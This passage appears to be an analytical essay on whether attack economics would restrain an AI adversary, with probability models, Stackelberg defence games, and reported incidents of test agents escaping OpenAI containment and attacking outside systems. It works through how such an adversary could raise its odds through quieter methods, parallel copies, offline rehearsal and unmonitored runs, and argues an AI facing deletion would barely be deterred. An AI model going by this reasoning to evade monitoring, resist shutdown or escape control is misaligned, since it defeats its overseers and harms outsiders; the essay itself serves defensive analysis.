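1. Almost everyone's defences have gaps, yet serious harm is rare.
2. Harm is rare because attackers weigh costs against gains, and most possible attacks are not worth the cost.
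3. An AI system that turned against people would face costs too.
4. Those costs would make it stop before it got past the defences that people can afford.

The evidence on cybercrime largely supports the argument's assumptions about criminals who want money. It is much less useful for judging the premises about AI, because an AI adversary with a single target would not need to make a profit.

The Microsoft researcher James Mickens joked in *This World of Ours* (2014) that an attacker is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or "not-Mossad". In his account, a good password and some common sense will probably stop not-Mossad, but nothing will stop Mossad, which would replace your phone with a piece of uranium to get your data. Anyone who extends the economic argument to AI assumes that an AI adversary would be not-Mossad. A single-target AI adversary would be determined by definition,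 as Mossad is, but it might have few of Mossad's other advantages, which include agents, money and drones.

### When the profit condition restrains nobody

Herley's profit condition doesn't restrain attackers if the prize is infinite or attacks are free, and he applied it only to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues similarly limited their study of AI and the economics of attacks to a capable crime group that is short of money and staff, wants as many profitable victims as possible, and has no interest in particular people.

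An attacker can have reason to keep trying for a very long time even if success has a finite value and each attempt costs money. Another attempt is worth making if p × V > c, where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $4, roughly what the operator in the NorForge case spent on AI for each site. An attacker who stands to gain $1,000 should stop once the chance of success falls below one in 250, but one to whom success is worth $1 billion should continue until it falls below one in 250 million.

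When an AI system that doesn't want money makes an attempt, it gives up only what else it could have done with the same computing time. A system that cared about only one target would have no other use for that time, so it would give up nothing by trying again, even if somebody else was paying thousands of dollars for the electricity. It would stop only when it ran out of computing power.

Most of the obstacles that protect people from criminals would also disappear. Unlike Klara, an adversary that starts with a name doesn't have to search for viable victims. It might be wrong about whether the attack will succeed, but it can't waste effort on thousands of other people. It also has no easier target to switch to, unlike the attacker who moved on when a FortiGate user's network proved hard to break into.

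Monetisation is less clear-cut. Herley observes that attackers who don't want money have often finished once they are in, because they only wanted a few screenshots or a copied file. An AI adversary that wanted to read one document would be in the same position. If it wanted to control a power station for a year, it would have to keep its access while engineers searched for it, which could be harder than breaking in. Turning access into lasting control might be as much of a bottleneck for such an adversary as a shortage of money mules is for a thief.

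Even an adversary with no interest in money would still face four limits: the price of computing, the difficulty of the attack, the time available and the risk that defenders catch it.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (p = 0.001). The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula that *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies to AI models that try the same problem repeatedly. For 1,000 attempts, this is 63%. A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts will therefore probably fail against an attacker who can make 1,000 of them.

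A thousand attempts to find a flaw need not cost much. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, in which an Anthropic model looked for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

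The risk of detection can matter far more than the price. Suppose each attempt also has a 1% chance (q = 0.01) of ending the campaign, because defenders notice the attacker and shut it out for good. Every campaign ends in either success or detection, and detection is ten times as likely at each attempt, so the chance of eventual success is

p ÷ (p + q) = 0.001 ÷ 0.011 ≈ 9%.

| Attempts the attacker is willing to make | Chance of success with no risk of detection | Chance of success with a 1% risk per attempt |
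|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 9% |

With the 1% risk, the average campaign is over after 91 attempts, so being willing to make thousands more gains the attacker almost nothing.

However, a patient attacker can choose quieter methods. Suppose a quieter method has a tenth of the chance of success at each attempt but a hundredth of the risk, so that p and q are both 0.0001. The chance of eventual success rises from 9% to 50%, but the average campaign now takes 5,000 attempts. At $50 an attempt, that would cost $250,000, which few criminals would pay for an even chance at one victim. An adversary whose attempts cost almost nothing could afford to use this method.

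The 9% figure also applies only to a single campaign. If ten copies of an AI system ran separate campaigns, and catching one did not hinder the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 61%. If the first detection exposed all ten, the chance would stay at about 9%.

A deadline limits an adversary even when nobody is looking for the adversary. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, one attempt a day for 90 days has just under a 9% chance of producing a success. The adversary could save time by making many attempts at once, but a thousand simultaneous attempts on a working system are hard to hide.

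Long plans can also fail because of the attacker's own mistakes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests a simple model of AI systems doing mathematics, in which every unit of work carries the same chance of an irrecoverable mistake. If that chance were 1% per step, a plan with 100 steps would succeed 37% of the time and one with 500 steps 0.7% of the time. The constant rate is a simplification even in mathematics. An intruder can also often recover from a mistake by starting again, unless the mistake has alerted the defenders.

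### Why attempts are not independent

The 63% figure holds only if the thousand attempts are independent. Real attempts at one target tend to fail together because they all meet the same defences.

Suppose that one target in ten has a flaw that each attempt has a 1% chance of finding, and that the other nine have no flaw the attacker can find. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.001, but the attacker succeeds only 10% of the time, whether they make a thousand attempts or a million. After 500 failures, the chance that the target has the flaw has dropped from 10% to less than 0.1%, so an attacker who weighs costs has good reason to give up.

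*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models that made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially as the number of attempts, k, grew. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power law, because the models almost never solved some of them. If the failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−0.3), for example, halving it takes ten times as many attempts. If every attempt instead had the same 0.1% chance of success, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would cut the failure rate from 37% to 0.005%. A defender who doesn't know how hard her system is to break should expect an attacker's failure rate to follow something closer to the slower curve.

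Copies of the same AI model may also rely on the same few weaknesses. Anthropic tested how often its model Claude Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into working attacks. Almost every successful run relied on the two most exploitable bugs, and without them the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to company figures quoted in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Fixing those two bugs would have stopped most of the attacks, however many copies of the model were trying.

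An attacker who learns from failure does better than the simple formula predicts. If p starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.001 percentage points after each attempt, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 99.8%. An attacker can also combine small successes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites reports from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts if they detect them and repair the weaknesses involved.

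### Sixty hours on one problem

An attack on HAWK shows what sustained AI effort on one problem can cost. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. An international team that included Leiden University researchers designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that halves its effective key length. The AI model Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, or $1,700 an hour.

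Cryptographers had expected an attack on the smallest version, HAWK-256, to take 2^64 steps. The new attack takes 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should recover a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same speed, 2^64 steps would have taken that server about 28,000 years. The $100,000 paid for the discovery, and anyone can now repeat the attack on HAWK-256 for the price of a few hours' computing.

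A criminal would have had no reason to spend $100,000 on finding the attack on HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was nothing to steal by breaking it, and the operator in the NorForge case could have broken into about 2,000 shops for the same money. Anthropic paid because its researchers were interested in the problem. An adversary fixed on one target would not need to profit from the attack either, and $100,000 is a small sum for anyone with access to a large data centre.

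Breaking an arbitrary target would probably cost more, because Anthropic was reporting one of its two strongest results, and its work on several other algorithms had produced only limited improvements. An adversary that needs to break one particular cipher can't switch to another that turns out to be weaker. Mythos Preview also had some help from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on managing the project. Persistence helped too, because after one AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work.

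Anthropic's other main result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, but much of the persistence came from people. Mythos Preview at first would not work on the problem because it judged an improvement impossible, and later it proposed switching to a different cipher. A researcher sent a handful of short messages telling it to stay on the target and look for difficult results. It then produced a billion tokens of output and sped up the best attack on a seven-round version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher has ten rounds, and even the seven-round attack is far too slow to use. Without prompting, the model behaved more like an opportunistic attacker than like Mallory, but defenders cannot rely on this reluctance because a few sentences were enough to overcome it.

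The researchers could also keep going because they worked in private. A wrong idea about HAWK used computing time but alerted no defender, so q was zero. The same was true of the search for flaws in OpenBSD, whose code anyone can download. An adversary that wanted to break into a particular company could work on its own copy of the company's software and approach the real system only when it had a promising attack. It would still have to learn about unusual settings and employees' habits from the company itself, and would risk discovery doing so.

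Some problems stay hard however long an attacker works on them. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work, so a thousand times as much computing offsets only about ten extra bits. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but that would have removed most of its advantage over rival schemes.

Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that the HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of known tools. The essay says ciphers such as AES should resist extra effort because their designers deliberately made them hard to untangle. It expresses less confidence in public-key cryptography, which includes HAWK, because too few people had studied the mathematical problems behind it. Similarly, Epoch AI reports that Mozilla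 rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of software vulnerability.

These judgements may not hold for later models. Anthropic warned against assuming that progress would stop, since a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

### Is training an AI like facing a hacker?

Whether developers are likely to create such an adversary is a separate dispute, and it depends partly on whether methods from computer security suit AI development. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that they do.

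In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a program accepts a kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may be able to construct one. The chance that a random input succeeds is therefore a poor guide to the chance that an intelligent attacker does. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes less from hostility than from optimisation, meaning any process that searches systematically for particular outcomes.

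His remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions, with extra defences only as a backup. A company that encrypts its password file has to hide the key somewhere. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little security, because an intruder who can read one hidden part of the disk can probably read them all. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the system can check a login against but can't turn back into the password.

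Yudkowsky applies the same principle to AI, arguing that developers should never build a system that runs a search which would hurt them if it found anything. If an AI is looking for a way to harm people and fails only because it lacks the ability, its developers have built the wrong system, however good their defences are. On this view, the economic argument is wrong from the start, because developers who rely on it accept an AI that is trying to do harm and hope that it runs out of time or money.

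Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalled an ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. He was interested that the company would send ants to anyone a customer named. But Schneier also warned in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) that thinking about worst cases brings "a certain blindness".

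Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism, replied that training a model is unlike facing a hacker. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives models good values 99% of the time keeps working, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, is not an adversary. Pope adds that good values don't require perfect resistance to manipulation. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI with good values could do the same.

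A 99% success rate is more reassuring for one model than for many. If developers trained 100 models with this method and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had bad values. The consequences would depend on whether the developers noticed in time and how much harm one such model could do.

Pope accepts that a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) would be an adversary and would call for a security mindset. He and Yudkowsky both want developers to avoid creating one, but Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder. Pope's reply therefore gives reason to think a single-target AI adversary is less likely, but not that ordinary defences would hold against one.

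*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that training involves a conflict even if nobody intends one. A system that learns better than people do could discover any mistake in its developers' assumptions about safety. The developers want it to behave as if those assumptions were true, while training pushes it towards what is true. This is a good reason to fear mistaken assumptions more as systems become more capable, but a system could discover a weakness without having a reason to exploit it. The same objection applies to *Reliability, security, and AI risk*, which calls any AI that is aware of its situation an adversary. An AI could understand its situation without wanting anything that conflicts with its developers' aims.

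In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for relying on theory and analogies instead of evidence. That criticism can also be made of both the comparison between AI and hackers and the more comforting one between AI and criminals who need a profit.

### An AI with more than one aim

An AI that cared about only one target would be an extreme case. One with many aims would have other uses for its computing time, and it would have something to lose if defenders caught it. If L is the value it places on everything it would lose, another attempt is worth making only if

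p × V > c + q × L.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, V must exceed 1,000c + 10L. Even if computing were free, success would have to be worth more than ten times what the AI stood to lose. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* makes the related suggestion that AIs that don't know they can escape or take over may not bother to try.

An AI with many aims might also have a choice of targets. If it wanted more computing power, it could attack any poorly protected data centre, and good defences would encourage it to go elsewhere, as they would any opportunistic attacker. But if it wanted to stop a particular laboratory from replacing it, it would have to target that laboratory.

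The same formula shows when an AI that weighs gains against losses would still attack. If it found a quieter method that cut q to 0.0001 and left p unchanged, success would need to be worth only a tenth of what it stood to lose. If its developers were about to delete it, L might be close to zero, and the risk of detection would hardly deter it. An overconfident AI might also misjudge the odds, as criminals do, and attack when a better-informed one would not. With the original figures, it would still succeed about one time in eleven.

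## Defence when attacks are cheap

A defence can protect people by making attacks unprofitable. It can also limit what an attacker achieves even if he keeps going, by blocking more of his attempts or removing him from the system sooner. Many defences do both, but when attacks become cheaper, only the first effect weakens.

### Raising the attacker's costs

At the end of *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley looked for defences that would exploit a criminal's need for profit. One was a small charge for every attempt, which the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed for email in 1992. An attack cannot be scalable if the attacker has to pay for each target. At a hundredth of a cent per email, the charge would have been $35,000 for the spam campaign that earned $2,800 from 350 million emails.

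An AI-tailored phishing email already costs about three cents, so the same charge would raise that cost by only a third of one per cent. A charge large enough to double the cost would also fall on honest senders, and an office that sent 10,000 emails a day would pay $300 a day.

An adversary that did not care about money would pay any charge it could afford, but the charge would still limit how many attempts it could make. If it had $10,000 and each attempt cost $10, an extra charge of $10 per attempt would cut the number it could make from 1,000 to 500. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the adversary's chance of succeeding at least once would fall from 63% to 39%.

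Herley's second example was address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program in different places in each computer's memory. An exploit that relies on a fixed location may then work on one machine and crash the program on the next, so the attacker has to do some work for every machine. Suppose the program has 65,536 equally likely layouts and picks a new one after each crash, and each guess costs the attacker a tenth of a cent. Breaking into a machine then costs about $66 on average, or $66 million for a million machines.

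That would make most mass attacks unprofitable, but $66 won't deter someone who wants to break into one particular machine. Randomisation can still stop him if the crashes from his wrong guesses alert the defender. If each wrong guess carries a 1% risk that the defender notices and shuts him out for good, his chance of success is about 0.15%. An attacker who finds a second flaw that reveals the layout doesn't have to guess.

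Herley thought researchers had neglected a third option, making victims harder to find. A bank could create phantom accounts that look worth robbing but only waste a thief's effort. In the example of a million people, an attacker took $1,000 from each of 50 victims. If each attempt cost $50, she broke even when 950 other people looked equally promising. If each attempt cost $0.50, the bank would have to add 99,000 convincing fakes before she only broke even.

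Phantom customers don't protect Alice if the attacker already knows which account is hers. A fake file or login inside her network could still help, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. An intruder who tries it sets off an alarm, even if the attack cost very little.

Defenders also build several layers of protection. Zhuo and colleagues argue that traditional defences rest on the assumption that attackers cannot afford to push through every layer at every target, and that AI agents undermine this assumption. Layers that only take up an attacker's time lose most of their value when an agent can do the work cheaply. If each of four such layers takes a skilled person a day's work at $400, getting through costs $1,600, but an agent that costs $4 per layer can do it for $16. If each layer instead stops nine attempts in ten, independently of the others, only one attempt in 10,000 gets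 through, whatever it costs.

### A game in which the defender moves first

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask how a defender should divide money between preventing break-ins and ending them quickly. They model the problem as a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game. The defender first commits to a level of protection, anticipating the attacker's response. The attacker sees that level and decides how much effort to make.

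The two sides race to find a flaw. The attacker makes an effort a and finds the flaw at a rate ra, where r measures how productive the effort is. The defender finds and repairs it at a rate m. The chance that the attacker gets there first is

ra ÷ (ra + m),

which has the same form as p ÷ (p + q), the chance that an intruder succeeds before a defender catches him. After a break-in, the defender repairs the damage at a rate μ, so the attacker keeps his access for an average time of 1/μ. If access is worth v to him per unit of time and each unit of effort costs c, his expected profit is

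(v/μ) × ra ÷ (ra + m) − ca.

He makes no effort at all if

m × μ ≥ vr ÷ c.

The defender can reach this threshold by finding flaws sooner, which makes the attacker less likely to find them first, or by responding faster, which reduces what the attacker gains from a successful attack. When the cost of attacking halves, the product of the defender's discovery and response rates has to double.

In Majumdar and Chavan's experiment on attacker cost, the defender's discovery and response rates both start at 1. Each unit of time with access is worth 4 to the attacker and costs the defender 8. Raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 0.6, and raising the response rate by 1 costs 1.2. They compare a defender who can raise both rates with one whose response rate stays at 1. The table gives the results at four levels of attacker cost; the total costs in the second row follow from their formulas. Expected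 compromise time includes cases in which the attacker never gets in, counted as zero. Total cost is the extra spending plus the expected loss.

| Cost of a unit of attack effort | Compromise time, response fixed | Compromise time, faster response allowed | Total cost, response fixed | Total cost, faster response allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 6.57 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 5.73 | 3.71 |
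| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 | 2.58 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are cheapest, the defender who can buy both discovery and response puts all the extra money into response, raising the response rate to 2.4. The attacker still gets in 73% of the time, compared with 79% against the defender who can buy only discovery, so nearly all the benefit comes from shorter break-ins. Buying discovery alone barely helps when attacks are this cheap, since a defender who bought nothing would have a total cost of 6.59, almost the same as one who bought the best amount of discovery.

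When an attack costs 0.6, both defenders buy just enough protection to deter it, and the one who can also speed up response spends less. When an attack costs 4 or more, the baseline defences deter the attacker without extra spending.

These figures are in the model's own units. Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters illustrative and did not fit them to data on real attacks, so 0.30 does not correspond to any number of hours, and the figures do not give a price at which real attackers would give up.

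In the formulas, an attacker whose effort costs nothing always finds flaws first, so the defender gains nothing by spending money on discovery. Raising the response rate to about 2.6 would still cut the defender's total cost from 8 to 5. An AI adversary with a single target and limited computing power could not make unlimited effort, so the defender could also lower its chances by finding flaws first.

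How an attacker's costs grow with effort determines whether any cost is high enough to deter the attacker completely. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, every unit of effort costs the same, so an attacker who cannot cover that cost stays away. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) examines a case in which the first bit of effort costs almost nothing and each further bit costs more. Doubling the cost then halves the attacker's effort and the defender's loss, but neither reaches zero, however high the cost.

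Varshney and Wu studied whether to divide a mobile network into separate modules. A boundary between modules gives the defender a place to detect intruders and contain them, but it also gives attackers another way in. They found that a boundary is worthwhile only if the improvement in detection and containment outweighs the added risk of attack and the overhead of coordinating the modules. In their experiments, neither a single block nor the largest possible number of modules was generally best.

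Fast response also helps only with harm that builds up over time. Each day that Jaguar Land Rover's factories were shut added to the loss, but a thief can copy a secret file in a minute, before even a team that responds within the hour can act. Majumdar and Chavan assume that losses are proportional to time, which fits a factory shutdown much better than the theft of a file.

### Can a defender close every gap?

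The game deals with one flaw at a time. Majumdar and Chavan also ask when a defender could close all of them, which is what the traditional threat model demands of Alice. They prove that she will eventually succeed if the list of possible attacks is finite, every repair works and lasts, and each open flaw has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery in every round of testing. With N flaws, she can be sure of having closed them all, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after

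log(N/δ) ÷ ε

rounds. With 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 1,382 rounds are enough for 99% confidence.

If new attacks keep appearing, the defender is guaranteed only to close each flaw eventually. There may never be a time when all of them are closed, and a persistent attacker needs only one open flaw.

Defence is much faster when one repair removes the cause of many flaws. If each round tests one of the 10,000 attacks at random, blocking them one at a time would take about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 100 families of equal size and one repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 520 rounds.

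The condition on discovery fails if testers have a blind spot, because ε is then zero for the flaws in it and no amount of further testing will find them. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that attack their own systems in closed, audited test environments, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Such agents could test far more than people can, but agents built on one model may all miss the same flaws.

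### What AI developers stand to lose

An AI developer that tests a powerful model is defending the rest of the world against that model. If the model escaped its control, the developer would bear only part of the harm, so it has the same reason to underspend on security as Gordon and Loeb's firm whose customers share the loss. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough and too often put their profits first.

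Outsiders have already suffered some of the harm. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that agents OpenAI was testing in July broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected American and Australian government websites or exposed ChatGPT users' private images.

Majumdar and Chavan's model suggests how much a developer's share of the loss could matter. When attacks are cheapest, a defender who bears the whole loss accepts an expected compromise time of 0.30. The figure would rise to 0.66 for a defender who bears a quarter of the loss and so buys little extra response, and to 0.82 for one who bears a tenth and buys none.

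OpenAI does appear to spend on security. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of its training and said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. After another agent got out on 20 September, the company again paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of each such training run before continuing it.

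OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November, frontier training ran without live internet access and the company's strongest models continually tested the containment. Engineers could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

In the leader–follower game, the tests raise the discovery rate and the halt order raises the response rate. But somebody has to notice a problem before giving the order. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. Noticing a problem and deciding to act could therefore take far longer than stopping the job. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the new system halts a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has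 reached the internet, which removes the human delay in that case.

These measures do not show whether OpenAI spends enough. A company can spend a great deal of money and still spend too little, as the incentive argument predicts, and the pauses came after failures that embarrassed the company and hurt other people. Publicity and the threat of regulation may explain why OpenAI acted, because they make a developer bear more of the loss. The escape in September, a month after OpenAI announced better controls, does not prove underspending either, since even a firm with the right budget suffers some breaches.

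Complying with outside pressure is still mostly voluntary. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several practices used to manage its risks, but that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Under the American proposal, which would go further, government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and independent examiners inside the companies would check that developers applied them. Such a binding standard would apply regardless of how much of the loss a developer expected to bear.

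### A small number of systems to guard

A developer also has an advantage over the two billion users Herley was writing about, because it has few systems to guard. Spending $10 on each of those users would cost $20 billion. The same sum would pay for $1 billion of protection at each of 20 research sites.

Developers can also watch their adversary more closely than a bank can watch a thief. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. In the example with a 1% risk of detection per attempt, the adversary had a 9% chance of succeeding before being caught. Raising that risk to 10% would cut the adversary's chance of success to about 1%.

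The reply shows that developers could afford very strong defences, but it gives them no reason to pay for them. They may also have more to guard than a count of sites suggests, since thousands of agents took part in the July escape. Before then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training runs with access to tools unmonitored. Herley recommends this kind of ranking to ordinary users, who can neglect attacks that earn little, but a system trying to escape could use any unmonitored run.

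A developer can spend heavily on containing each system only while it controls every copy. With an open model such as DeepSeek v4 Flash, whoever runs a copy decides how much to spend.
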